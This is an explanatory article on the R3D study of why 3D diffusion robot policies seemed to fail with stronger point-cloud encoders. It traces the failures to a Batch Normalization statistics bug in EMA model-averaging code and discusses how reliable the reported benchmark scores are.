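# The R3D study of why 3D robot policies failed with stronger encoders

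## What is a 3D robot policy, and what did the study ask?

A 3D robot policy is a neural network that turns a three-dimensional view of a scene into robot movements. Researchers expected these policies to improve with more powerful vision networks, but found that the policies got much worse. In *R3D*, published in April 2026, Hong, Wu and colleagues blamed Batch Normalization, a common way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, and the lack of data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training inputs that keep a network from memorising them. In a revised version (2026), they still blamed the lack of data augmentation, but traced the trouble with Batch Normalization to a bug in widely copied code. They reported that the method works about as well as its alternatives once the bug is fixed.

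### The paper and its two versions

Eleven researchers at Zhejiang University and ShanghaiTech University wrote the R3D study. Zhengdong Hong, Shenrui Wu and Haozhe Cui contributed equally, and Jiayuan Gu of ShanghaiTech is the corresponding author. Gu also led the work on ManiSkill2, one of the simulators the team used to test its policy, and co-wrote Point-SAM, the 3D vision network the policy builds on.

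By September 2026, the revised version had replaced the version dated 16 April 2026 on the preprint server arXiv. Besides changing the account of Batch Normalization, the authors added a third simulated benchmark, tests of each augmentation technique on its own, and measurements of how fast the policy runs. The title and most of the success rates stayed the same.

Hong and colleagues have since withdrawn their older explanation, but it is still easy to find. The project page for *R3D*, in a copy from April 2026, lists Batch Normalization as a root cause of the failure, and so does the page where they released their trained network, in a copy from May.

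### Learning from demonstrations

The policies in the study learn by imitation. Someone demonstrates a task several times while a computer records the sensor readings at each moment and the robot's next action. A network then trains on these pairs to produce similar actions from similar readings. Nobody writes rules for the task or defines a reward. For the real-robot experiments, people steered the arm through each task 50 times by remote control.

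A well-known weakness of this method is that the network is trained only on the situations in its demonstrations. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off course, the sensor data differs slightly from anything in the training data. The next action is then a little worse, and the error grows until the robot misses the cup. Fifty demonstrations are also few enough for a large network to memorise. The policy then reproduces its training examples almost perfectly but fails when the cup is somewhere new, which is called overfitting.

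Imitation also copies unwanted behavior. In the April version, Hong and colleagues describe demonstrations in which the robot's joints sometimes stopped moving. Policies trained on them froze mid-task and never started again, so the authors removed the motionless frames from their simulated training data.

### From depth cameras to point clouds

An ordinary camera records a colour for each pixel. A depth camera also records the distance to the surface seen at that pixel. The camera's optics determine the direction each pixel points in, and the direction and distance together give a location in space. Calculating this for every pixel produces a point cloud, a set of points that each have three coordinates and often a colour. In the R3D study, each point has six numbers, three for position and three for colour.

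At first these coordinates are relative to the camera. To express them relative to the base of the robot, engineers have to measure where the camera sits and which way it faces, a step called calibration. After calibrating several cameras, they can merge the clouds into one set of points. The real robot in the study has two depth cameras, one beside the workspace and one on the arm, which together yield between 200,000 and 400,000 points. That is far too many for fast control, so the software cuts away everything outside the workspace and thins the rest to 8,192 points. For training, it thins them by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already picked, so that small objects keep some points.

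Working from 3D points instead of plain images should make a policy less sensitive to where the camera is. If someone moves the camera half a metre to the left, nearly every pixel of the image changes, but the coordinates of a cup relative to the robot's base stay the same. A policy that works on images has to learn from examples that the two pictures show one scene, whereas the coordinates already give a policy that works on points much of this information. Points should also make it easier to move skills between robots, since two different arms can share one system of coordinates even if their cameras sit in different places.

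There is some evidence for the first of these advantages. Ke, Gkanatsios and Fragkiadaki (2025), in *3D Diffuser Actor*, write that 3D policies have generalized better than 2D ones across camera viewpoints. But the advantage has limits. A camera in a new place also covers different surfaces and misses others, so the cloud does change. The coordinates are only as good as the calibration, and as researchers at Carnegie Mellon University note in *The 3D Precision Gap* (2026), camera mounts drift and vibrate in practice. Jia, Wang and colleagues, in *PointMapPolicy* (2025), add that current point-cloud methods struggle to capture fine detail. The two versions of the R3D study differ on this point too. The April version speaks of "inherent viewpoint invariance", while the revised version has 3D policies merely reducing their sensitivity to the camera set-up, which seems to me​

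rit more confidence. Neither version reports a test with cameras in new positions or a policy moved to a second type of robot, so both advantages belong to the study's motivation and not to its findings.

### Encoder, decoder and diffusion

A 3D policy has two main parts. The encoder turns the point cloud into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene. The decoder turns those features and the robot's current joint positions into a sequence of actions.

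For years the usual encoder was PointNet, a design from 2017. PointNet applies one small network to every point separately, which gives each point its own list of features. It then pools the lists, typically by keeping the largest value of each feature across all the points. The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the points, which suits point clouds because their points have no natural order. But pooling reduces the whole scene to a single list of numbers. Stronger encoders such as Uni3D group neighbouring points into patches, then process the patches with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which can relate each patch to all the others.

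The decoders in the study mostly follow a method called diffusion policy. Training adds random noise to a sequence of actions from a demonstration, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the features of the scene. To generate actions, the decoder starts from a sequence of random numbers, a^(K), and removes a little of the predicted noise in each of K steps. The robot then carries out the resulting clean sequence, a^(0).

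This is an indirect way to choose a movement, but it can handle demonstrations that do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that learns to output the average path will steer straight into the obstacle. A diffusion decoder can produce either path, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

DP3 (3D Diffusion Policy) combined a PointNet-style encoder with a diffusion decoder in 2024, and most later 3D policies build on it or are compared with it. The DP3 paper also reported that more powerful encoders gave worse policies, which the R3D study calls the scaling paradox.

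### Normalization and the EMA copy

The dispute over the cause concerns two parts of the training setup. The first is normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a range where training works well. Batch Normalization does this using averages over a batch of training examples, and stores long-run versions of those averages, called running statistics, for use after training. Layer Normalization computes its averages from each example alone and stores no running statistics.

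The second is the EMA copy. Training changes a network's weights in many small, noisy steps, so programmers often keep another copy whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained ones, with recent values counting most. This smoother copy controls the robot. The faulty code updated the copy's weights but not its running statistics, which harms Batch Normalization but not Layer Normalization.

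### What the authors set out to learn

The April version starts from the question of why 3D policies fail to benefit from better encoders. The revised version divides this into five questions: whether Batch Normalization is really unsuitable for 3D policies, which kinds of augmentation matter, whether stronger encoders help if they are pretrained on another 3D task, whether a deeper decoder helps, and whether a second camera still helps when the policy already works in 3D.

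Hong and colleagues mostly answer this question by changing one component, retraining the policy and comparing success rates (the share of test attempts in which the robot completes its task). Their conclusions therefore depend on those tests.

### The RoboTwin 2.0 simulator

Most of the comparisons use *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a simulator for two-armed robots. It has 50 tasks, such as hitting a block with a hammer, placing a shoe or opening a microwave. Programs produce the demonstrations, so nobody has to steer a robot by hand. The R3D study uses five tasks in each of two settings and trains a separate policy for every task. Each task has 50 demonstrations, and the point clouds contain 1,024 points.

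In the "Easy" setting, the table is clean. The "Hard" setting adds irrelevant objects and varies the lighting, surface textures and table height. Under the official protocol, all 50 demonstrations come from clean scenes, so these changes appear only in testing, and few policies perform well with them. Chen and colleagues found that DP3 averaged 55.2% over all 50 tasks in the Easy setting and 5.0% in the Hard one. They cautioned that DP3's strong Easy result was partly due to the simulator, which supplies perfect point clouds and removes the background cleanly.

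The "Hard" scores in the R3D study do not seem to follow the same protocol as the official results from Chen and colleagues. In the Hard setting, Chen and colleagues report a 3% success rate for DP3 at adjusting a bottle, while both versions of the R3D study report 62%. For the hammer task in the Easy setting, both sources report 72%. Training on disordered scenes instead of clean ones could produce the gap on the bottle task, but neither version states which demonstrations the Hard policies trained on. The study's Hard scores are safer to compare with each other than with the official results.

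Newer results on the same benchmark need similar care. StarVLA's *RoboTwin Evaluation* lists several models that average about 88% over all 50 tasks, but they trained on 500 randomized demonstrations per task as well as the 50 clean ones.

### How many attempts stand behind a score

The official protocol calls for 100 test attempts per task in each setting, as Hugging Face's *RoboTwin 2.0* guide also specifies. Hong and colleagues say they follow the official protocol for demonstrations and points, but neither version gives the number of simulated attempts. Both versions report 50 attempts per task for each method on the real robot.

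With 50 attempts, each success adds two percentage points, so every score must be an even number. The scores from the real robot are all even. The main simulation results include odd numbers such as 91%, 85% and 87%, which rules out a single run of 50 attempts and fits the official 100. But in the revised version's comparison of normalization methods, 20 of the 21 task scores for policies with the repaired code are even. That would be very unlikely with 100 attempts, which suggests that many of these scores are based on 50. This remains a guess because one score, 41%, is odd.

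The number matters because a success rate is an estimate. If a policy's true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the typical error of a rate measured over n attempts, its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, its measured success rate over 50 attempts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points, so a score anywhere between 46% and 74% would be unremarkable. With 100 attempts, the standard error falls to about 5 points. The difference between two such policies' scores, at 50 attempts each, has a standard error of nearly 10 points because both scores are uncertain. Averaging over tasks reduces the error, so the mean of five tasks with 100 attempts each, all near 60%, has a standard error of about 2 points.

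The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a policy fails all 100 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. This hardly matters when the policy it is compared with scores 60%.

The two versions of the study show how much scores can vary. Both report DP3 with a PointNet encoder and Layer Normalization, a combination the bug does not affect. It scored 79%, 57% and 43% on three tasks in the April version, and 72%, 60% and 41% in the revised version. The authors do not explain the change, but chance alone could easily account for it.

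Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same demonstrations can produce a better or worse policy. Neither version reports how much the scores vary between runs. Hong and colleagues also say that researchers in the field commonly test a policy at several stages of training and report the best result. This makes policies look better than they are, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

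## Why did researchers think stronger 3D encoders made worse policies?

The belief that stronger 3D encoders make worse policies, called the scaling paradox, comes mainly from one set of experiments in *3D Diffusion Policy* (Ze, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DP3. When the researchers replaced DP3's small encoder with four better-known ones, the policy almost stopped working. But all four replacements included Batch Normalization, which DP3's encoder does not have, so the experiments could not show that the encoders' strength caused the failure.

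### DP3's encoder against four others

DP3's encoder is a simplified PointNet. It receives only the coordinates of each point, without colour, and reduces the whole scene to 64 numbers. Its small network has three layers, with Layer Normalization between them.

Ze and colleagues compared this encoder with a standard PointNet and three later designs. PointNet++ applies small PointNets to groups of neighbouring points, then to groups of those groups. PointNeXt is a modernised PointNet++. Point Transformer uses attention to pass information between neighbouring points. The three later designs beat PointNet on ordinary 3D vision problems, such as recognising objects.

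The comparison covered six simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each. Three tasks used a robot hand (hammering, opening a door and turning a pen) and three used a gripper (assembling, disassembling and pushing with a stick). The team trained every policy three times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 attempts after every 200 passes through the training data. They averaged the five best results from each run, so each task score averages 300 attempts and is biased upward because it includes only the best results.

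| Encoder in DP3 | Average success rate | Tasks with a score above 0% |
|---|---|---|
| DP3's own encoder | 78.3% | 6 of 6 |
| PointNet | 15.7% | 3 of 6 |
| PointNeXt | 2.3% | 1 of 6 |
| PointNet++ | 2.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Point Transformer | 1.0% | 1 of 6 |
| PointNeXt, pre-trained | 8.8% | 2 of 6 |
| PointNet++, pre-trained | 6.8% | 3 of 6 |

Without pre-training, the three later designs succeeded only at turning the pen, with scores between 6% and 14%. Even these successes mean little, because a policy can apparently turn the pen occasionally without having learned much. Two older imitation methods in the same paper scored 8% to 10% on that task but failed completely at opening the door.

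The result was the same on a real robot. Ze and colleagues trained policies on 50 demonstrations of picking up a cube in a cluttered scene and placing it in a bowl. DP3 usually succeeded with its own encoder but failed with PointNeXt.

These results fitted what some researchers already believed. Ze and colleagues cited earlier work on control from images, which had found that a well-designed small encoder could beat large pre-trained ones. Ten demonstrations are also very few for a large network, so overfitting was a plausible explanation, though it explains a poor policy better than one that fails 300 times out of 300. Ze and colleagues did not claim to know the cause and left the failures of the other encoders for future work.

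### Taking PointNet apart

They did investigate the standard PointNet, which is close enough to DP3's encoder to convert into it step by step. They varied the type of layer (convolutional or linear), the number of features per point before the final layer (1,024 or 256), and whether the network used Batch Normalization or a T-Net. A T-Net is a small extra network that predicts how to rotate or otherwise transform the point cloud before the main network processes it.

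The first two choices made little difference. With neither a T-Net nor Batch Normalization, the policy averaged 72.5% with convolutional layers and 1,024 features, and 72.3% with linear layers and 256 features. The other two mattered a great deal, as these averages for the linear, 256-feature network show:

| | With Batch Normalization | Without Batch Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| With T-Net | 18.2% | 26.8% |
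| Without T-Net | 19.8% | 72.3% |

Removing only the T-Net or only Batch Normalization from PointNet barely helped, but removing both raised the success rate by 54 points. Ze and colleagues concluded that these two components were the "primary inhibitors" of PointNet's performance. They suggested that a T-Net is unnecessary when the camera doesn't move, but didn't explain why Batch Normalization hurt performance.

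Their remark about the T-Net explains why it might not help, but not why it would hurt performance so much. The T-Net may distort the coordinates, which a robot needs to know exactly. Batch Normalization may also be the cause, since the T-Net in the original PointNet design has its own Batch Normalization layers. The paper doesn't specify which of these layers the team removed. If they removed only the ones in the main network, the 26.8% policy still contained some, and the 72.3% policy was the only one in the table without any.

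### What DP3 showed about normalization

Hong and colleagues describe the DP3 result more strongly than Ze and colleagues did in the DP3 paper. In the revised version of the R3D study, they write that DP3 found Layer Normalization significantly better than Batch Normalization and concluded that policies must use Layer Normalization. Ze and colleagues wrote only that Batch Normalization held PointNet back and that Layer Normalization "could help stabilize training", and they did not compare the two directly.

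Two of R3D's experiments together come close to a direct comparison of Layer Normalization and Batch Normalization. Removing Layer Normalization from DP3's encoder lowered the average from 78.3% to 73.0%, almost the same as the 72.3% for the converted PointNet with no normalization. Adding Batch Normalization to that PointNet lowered its average to 19.8%. So on nearly identical networks, Layer Normalization helped a little and Batch Normalization did much worse than no normalization.

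That result is strange because the technique usually makes networks easier to train. It now looks more like a software fault than a weakness of the technique. Ze and colleagues built DP3 on the official code for Diffusion Policy, the image-based method DP3 extends, and Hong and colleagues later traced the problem to the EMA bug in that code. DP3 itself was unaffected because its encoder uses Layer Normalization.

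### Two changes at once

Hong and colleagues point out that PointNet++, PointNeXt and Point Transformer all use Batch Normalization by default. Whenever Ze and colleagues put in a stronger encoder, they therefore changed the normalization too. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to test both small and strong encoders with and without Batch Normalization. They found that the small encoder worked without Batch Normalization and mostly failed with it, and that the strong encoders failed with it, but nobody had tried the strong encoders without it.

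"Scaling" is also too strong a word for this experiment, which compared different designs instead of making one design steadily larger. The closest it came to testing size was the change from 256 to 1,024 features, which had no visible effect once the T-Net and Batch Normalization were removed.

I think the objection is a convincing reason to doubt the old conclusion, but it doesn't fully explain the old numbers. With Batch Normalization, the small encoder still averaged about 20%, while the strong ones averaged 1% to 2%. Perhaps the deeper encoders did worse because they contain more Batch Normalization layers, or because they really were at a disadvantage with only ten demonstrations. Hong and colleagues made the missing comparison with a different encoder, Uni3D, on different tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and it did slightly better than PointNet. That shows a strong encoder can work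 in DP3, but not how Point Transformer would have done on the original six tasks.

### What later policies used

In the revised version of their study, Hong and colleagues write that earlier 3D policies "almost universally" use a light PointNet encoder. Their main example is *ManiFlow*, in which Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a large new transformer decoder but kept DP3's small encoder, changing it only by removing the max pooling. Max pooling loses geometric detail that precise movements need.

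With the new design, ManiFlow averaged 61.9% on five two-armed tasks from the first version of the RoboTwin simulator, compared with 42.7% for DP3, with 50 demonstrations per task. Yan and colleagues had also changed how the policy generates actions, so the gain can't be credited to the decoder alone. Still, the result showed that a policy could improve a lot without a stronger encoder.

Yan and colleagues' stated reasons for keeping the small encoder were simplicity and efficiency, not that larger encoders made policies worse. They warned that it might be too limited for complex everyday scenes and named pre-trained 3D models, including Uni3D, as a way to improve it.

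DP3's first author, Yanjie Ze, also switched to a different encoder. *Generalizable Humanoid Manipulation with 3D Diffusion Policies* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, October 2024) introduced iDP3, an improved DP3 for a humanoid robot. iDP3 replaces the fully connected encoder with a convolutional "pyramid" encoder, which combines features from several layers. The team wanted the robot to move more smoothly and accurately when it learned from human demonstrations, which are shakier than those a program produces.

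They tested the change by counting successful grasps of a cup. With DP3's encoder and the other improvements in place, the robot succeeded in 58 of 127 attempts (46%). With the new encoder it succeeded in 75 of 139 (54%), and with convolution but no pyramid, in 49 of 131 (37%). The new encoder's eight-point gain has a standard error of about six points even if the attempts were independent, so it is weak evidence that the new encoder is better. But the result does show that DP3's encoder can be replaced without ruining the policy.

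The strongest policy in that comparison used ordinary images and a pre-trained image encoder. The team trained the encoder further on the robot's demonstrations, and the policy succeeded in 99 of 147 attempts (67%). Ze and colleagues suspected that pre-training gave it the advantage, and noted that no comparable pre-trained 3D models existed for robotics. Seven months after the DP3 paper, its first author, Ze, was therefore treating the lack of a good pre-trained 3D encoder as a handicap.

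Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) went much further in *FP3*, building a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) that used pre-trained Uni3D encoders of 300 million parameters each. They observed that most point-cloud policies used small encoders, but argued for large pre-trained ones because these had done better in image-based policies. They first trained FP3 on 60,000 demonstrations of many tasks, then on 80 demonstrations of each test task.

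FP3 averaged 95% on four real tasks in familiar surroundings, while DP3 averaged 22.5%. Most of that difference came from pre-training. Without it, FP3 averaged 30%, which is too close to DP3's score to call a real improvement with 80 attempts each. But FP3 did not collapse, even though it is a very large network and was trained on only 80 demonstrations per task. FP3's encoder, Uni3D, scored 0% when Hong and colleagues first put it into DP3 with Batch Normalization, according to their April version. Yang and colleagues' result with FP3 makes it hard to blame that failure on the encoder's size.

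*Hyper-DP3* (2026), published a month after the April version of the R3D study, reports that existing 3D policies still typically combined a light point encoder with a heavy decoder. It criticizes them for wasting parameters and making decisions slowly. Light encoders appeal to anyone worried about speed, so their popularity is not good evidence that everyone believed in the scaling paradox.

### Larger encoders that worked

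Evidence against the belief predates the DP3 paper. In *Point Cloud Matters* (February 2024), Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared ways of giving a robot visual information on 19 simulated tasks. For point clouds, they tested a PointNet with 0.14 million parameters and SpUNet34, a 39.2-million-parameter network that divides space into small cells and computes only on those that contain points. They trained both from scratch with two kinds of decoder.

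With a decoder called ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), which predicts a sequence of actions at once, PointNet's task scores averaged 39% and SpUNet34's averaged 37%. With a diffusion decoder, the averages were 23% and 20%. SpUNet34 is 280 times larger but did slightly worse with both decoders, which supports the view that size alone does not help. However, the drop was much smaller than in DP3. At picking up a cube with the diffusion decoder, SpUNet34 scored 71% and PointNet 70%. Pre-training SpUNet34 on 3D scenes improved its average.

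Zhu and colleagues wrote their own code base using the general-purpose tools Hydra and PyTorch Lightning. SpUNet normally uses Batch Normalization, and if they kept that default, their results show it working in a 3D policy outside the code that DP3 inherited, two years before Hong and colleagues found the bug.

A month after the DP3 paper, *RISE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reported success on a real robot with a different large-encoder design. RISE runs a point cloud through a 3D version of ResNet, a standard image network, and passes the resulting 60 to 80 features to a transformer and then a diffusion decoder. With 50 demonstrations per task, it beat the image-based policies tested against it. In a task of picking up a cup, pouring out balls and putting the cup down, RISE reached the last step in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 of 20 for Diffusion Policy.

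Wang and colleagues, who developed RISE, also tested DP3. They thought its network had too little capacity, the opposite of the DP3 paper's conclusion. Their own encoder was not especially deep, though, and they found a shallow one sufficient. It was a ResNet, and ResNets normally use Batch Normalization, so RISE may be another case of Batch Normalization working, but they don't specify which normalization they used.

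3D Diffuser Actor, the policy by Ke and colleagues, is a weaker counterexample. It takes features from a pre-trained image network and places them at the matching points in 3D, so its success is weak evidence about networks that learn directly from point clouds. Yan and colleagues tested it on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives a robot five instructions in a row, and it completed 3.35 of them on average. With ManiFlow's method of generating actions, the average rose to 4.03.

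## Why did policies with Batch Normalization score 1% and 0%?

The policies failed because the robot ran on a smoothed copy of the trained network, the EMA copy, whose Batch Normalization layers still rescaled their inputs with averages from before training. The trained network itself worked. In the April version of the R3D study, Hong and colleagues had not found this bug and blamed small training batches. They fixed the code for the revised version, and the two policies scored 55% and 62%.

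### The April scores

In the April version, Hong and colleagues trained DP3 on three RoboTwin tasks with two encoders, the light PointNet and the stronger Uni3D. They gave each encoder Batch Normalization (BN) in one run and Layer Normalization (LN) in another. These are the success rates in percent:

| Encoder in DP3 | Hit block with hammer | Move card | Place shoe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
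| PointNet, BN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PointNet, LN | 79 | 57 | 43 | 59.6 |
| Uni3D, BN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Uni3D, LN | 86 | 60 | 48 | 64.7 |

Only the LN rows allow a comparison of encoders, and there the stronger one scored higher. Both BN policies had collapsed, so their scores give no information about how good their encoders are. The smaller encoder, PointNet, scored 3%, which is probably three successes in 100 attempts. If two equally bad policies had three lucky successes between them, all three would go to PointNet one time in eight.

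The DP3 paper had already reported that PointNet does badly with BN. The new result, in the last row, was that a strong encoder worked in DP3 with LN. This was good evidence that BN was involved in the scaling paradox, but it didn't show what was wrong with BN.

### What Batch Normalization calculates

For each point, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a channel, and BN treats every channel separately. During training, it collects all the values x₁, …, x_m that a channel takes in the current batch and computes their mean and variance:

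μ_B = (x₁ + … + x_m)/m

σ²_B = ((x₁ − μ_B)² + … + (x_m − μ_B)²)/m

It then replaces each value x with

y = γ(x − μ_B)/√(σ²_B + ε) + β.

The subtraction and division give the channel a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β as ordinary weights, so training can give the channel a different range if that works better.

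This formula doesn't suit a robot at work. The robot sees one scene at a time, so there is no batch to average over, and its next movement shouldn't depend on which other scenes the computer happens to process alongside. Each BN layer therefore also keeps a running mean and a running variance, and updates them with every training batch:

μ_run ← 0.9 μ_run + 0.1 μ_B

σ²_run ← 0.9 σ²_run + 0.1 σ²_B

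The weight of 0.1 is the default in PyTorch, the software library behind these policies. PyTorch's *Patching Batch Norm* notes that the layer makes these updates in place, overwriting the stored values. PyTorch starts the running mean at 0 and the running variance at 1, but after 50 batches these starting values contribute only about 0.5% of the result.

After training, the layer uses the stored values instead of the batch's own:

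y = γ(x − μ_run)/√(σ²_run + ε) + β

So BN does one calculation in training and another in use. The two agree only if the running statistics describe the numbers that pass through the layer.

### Were the batches too small?

Hong and colleagues wrote in April that Batch Normalization works poorly with small batches and high variance, both of which they considered typical of imitation learning. They gave the same explanation on the project page but did not mention variance.

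Small batches can make Batch Normalization's outputs noisy. If a channel's values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 7 should become (7 − 5)/2 = 1, with γ = 1 and β = 0. But a batch gives only an estimate of the mean, with a standard error of 2/√m for m independent values. With four values, the estimate is typically off by about 1, so the output for the same input varies between about 0.5 and 1.5 from batch to batch, and the network has to learn from this noise.

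With 256 values, the typical error falls to 0.125, and the output stays between about 0.94 and 1.06. The April version's appendix gives 256 as DP3's batch size on RoboTwin. It could instead have been 128, because a note on the table of scores mentions DP3's default settings, and the default in the DP3 paper was 128. Neither batch size is small, since image networks routinely train with BN on 32 images at a time.

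The actual number of values is much larger, because most layers of a PointNet process every point separately. With 1,024 points per cloud, a batch of 256 clouds supplies 262,144 values for each channel. These values are far from independent, since neighbouring points are similar, as are successive moments of a demonstration. But even if each cloud counts as one value, there are still 256 values per channel.

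The explanation also doesn't fit the size of the failure well. Noisy averages might make a policy somewhat worse, but these policies almost never succeeded. The April version includes no measurement of how much the averages varied between batches and no run with a larger batch to see whether the scores improved.

### The copy that controls the robot

The fault was in the step between training and use. Programmers keep an EMA copy because policies trained by imitation are erratic. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2024), Block, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert controlling simulated walking robots. They made the problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 expert demonstrations. The networks' error in predicting the expert's actions fell smoothly, but their walking performance varied widely, sometimes from one training update to the next.

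Block and colleagues traced the swings to the randomness of the training batches. Each update changes the weights slightly, which changes each action slightly, and those changes build up over hundreds of steps. They found that averaging the weights over many updates helped, with "essentially no downsides", while larger networks and standard remedies for overfitting didn't.

If θ stands for a weight in the trained network, the matching weight in the copy changes after every update by

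θ_copy ← λθ_copy + (1 − λ)θ.

The closer λ is to 1, the longer the copy's memory. The robotics company D-Robotics hosts a version of the updating code that credits Diffusion Policy in its first line. There, after t earlier updates,

λ = 1 − t^(−2/3),

with a ceiling of 0.9999. For the first two updates λ is 0, so the copy simply takes over the trained weights. After 1,000 updates λ is 0.99, and the copy averages over roughly the last hundred.

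All this works for weights. But PyTorch distinguishes between a network's parameters, which training adjusts directly, and its buffers, which are other numbers it has to store. In a BN layer, the scale γ and shift β are parameters, while the running mean and variance are buffers. The updating code goes through only the parameters of each layer, so it never changes the buffers.

Whoever wrote the code had thought about BN, because the code has a special rule for BN layers that copies γ and β directly instead of averaging them. But the rule doesn't copy the running statistics. This is an easy mistake to make. In *EMA Update of bn buffer*, a GitHub issue reposted by Lightrun, a programmer points out the same omission in another project's code.

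The copy doesn't update its own running statistics either, because the code switches it to evaluation mode at the start, and in that mode BN layers use their stored statistics without changing them. The trained network's running statistics stay up to date, but that network doesn't control the robot. By the end of training, the copy has well-trained weights but still has the running statistics it was created with.

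### What stale statistics do

For a network that starts from scratch, those statistics are a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The channel in the earlier example has a true mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so an input of 7 should become (7 − 5)/2 = 1. With the stale statistics, it becomes (7 − 0)/1 = 7, so the layer passes its input to the scale and shift without normalizing it.

The damage becomes clearer when several inputs go through the same channel. In most of these networks, the next step is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

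| Input | Correct output | After ReLU | Stale output | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

With correct statistics, this channel is active only for inputs above the average, and later layers have learned to rely on that. Stale statistics make it active for nearly every input, and much more strongly than it ever was in training.

The error can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose each BN layer in a network should divide its input by 2 but divides by 1 instead. Ignoring the means, the signal would be twice as large as it should be after the first layer, four times after the second and eight times after the third. After ten layers, it would be about a thousand times too large. If the true standard deviations were below 1, the signal would become too small instead.

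A correct LN layer further on can undo an overall change of scale, but not errors that differ between channels. Each channel has its own true mean and variance, so each is wrong by a different amount. One channel might be ten times too strong while another is too weak to have any effect, and rescaling them together preserves that imbalance. Transformers normally use LN, so Uni3D's BN layers are probably in the small network that prepares the patches of points for its transformer. A few faulty layers there would be enough to distort everything computed after them.

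In the revised version, Hong and colleagues add that the wrong features lead the robot into situations its training data doesn't contain, where its errors compound. Block and colleagues found that tiny changes to a network's weights could ruin a long attempt, which supports this explanation. Stale statistics are usually a much bigger disturbance than those weight changes, and they are present at every step.

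But the bug need not reduce the score to zero. The harm depends on how far the true statistics are from the stale ones. If a channel has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, the copy handles it almost correctly. The harm also depends on how many layers the error can grow through, which may be why PointNet with BN did less badly than the deeper encoders in the DP3 paper. That explanation is a guess, because Hong and colleagues did not repeat the 2024 experiments with repaired code.

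### Pre-trained encoders

A pre-trained encoder already has running statistics from its earlier training, so its copy may not start from 0 and 1. The updating code from D-Robotics accepts an existing network as the copy and leaves its buffers as they are, so the starting statistics depend on the order of steps in the training program.

If the program loads the pre-trained encoder before making the copy, the copy starts with the statistics from pre-training. These describe different data and become less accurate as the encoder's weights change, but they could still be much better than the default mean of 0 and variance of 1. If the example channel had a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 in pre-training, the copy would turn an input of 7 into 2. The correct output is 1, and a copy with the default statistics would output 7. If the program makes the copy first and then loads the pre-trained encoder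 into only the trained network, the copy gets the weights at the next update but keeps the default statistics.

Pre-training may have slightly improved PointNet++ and PointNeXt in the experiments by Ze and colleagues because the encoders inherited less inaccurate statistics. Better features could also explain the improvement, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The Uni3D policy in the April table probably had no such help. Hong and colleagues started its transformer from the weights of an image network, which has no layers for preparing patches of 3D points. The BN layers in that part of the policy would have been new, starting with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

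The bug would not harm a pre-trained encoder whose weights and statistics both stay fixed during policy training, provided the copy starts with the right statistics, because the copy would never go out of date.

### Why the bug was hard to see

The training loss, which measures how well the network predicts the noise or the actions in the demonstrations, can fall normally while the copy becomes useless. The program calculates the loss with the trained network in training mode, where BN uses the averages of the current batch, so the loss doesn't depend on the copy or any running statistics.

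In imitation learning, policies commonly reach a low loss and still fail on the robot, as the experiments by Block and colleagues show. Overfitting also produces this combination, so it is weaker evidence of a bug in the code than it would ordinarily be.

A quick test, controlling the robot with the trained network instead of the copy, would have exposed the bug. The trained network's running statistics are current, so it should perform reasonably well, whereas small batches would have harmed it too. Neither version of the study includes this test.

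LN escapes the bug because it has nothing to store. For a single point with d features x₁, …, x_d, it computes the mean M and variance V of those d numbers and replaces each feature with

y_j = γ_j(x_j − M)/√(V + ε) + β_j.

If a point has the features 2, 4, 6 and 8, then M and V are both 5. Before the scale and shift, the features become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The result is the same in training and in use, whatever else is in the batch. The scale and shift are parameters, so the faulty code updates them correctly. RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LN that divides by the root mean square without subtracting a mean, is safe for the same reason.

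The original *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem in much the same way. It used a standard image network, ResNet-18, but replaced its BN with Group Normalization. Group Normalization computes its averages over groups of channels within a single image, so it also stores none. Chi and colleagues wrote that the replacement made training stable and was important when used with an exponential moving average.

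The 2023 paper behind the code that DP3 inherited contained a warning about BN and EMA copies, but this was a single remark about image encoders and didn't mention running statistics or a fault in the code. The fault had no effect on the original policy, whose image encoder had no BN. It began to affect results when researchers reused the code and added 3D encoders with BN.

### The repair

Hong and colleagues kept averaging the weights, but their repaired code also copies three buffers from the trained network to the EMA copy: the running mean, the running variance and a counter of the batches processed. With PyTorch's default settings, the calculation doesn't use the counter, so only the mean and variance affect the result. Other software has copied buffers this way for some time. For example, MMagic, a toolbox for generating and editing images, has a function just for this.

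The repair is approximate. The copy's weights are averages over many updates, but its running statistics now come from the trained network and reflect only the last few dozen batches. An exact repair would use the statistics of the numbers that pass through the copy's own layers, which a programmer could get by running training data through the copy once more at the end. The two sets of statistics should be close when the weights are changing slowly, as they usually are late in training.

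With the repaired code, the policies scored as follows, again in percent:

| Encoder in DP3 | Hit block with hammer | Move card | Place shoe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
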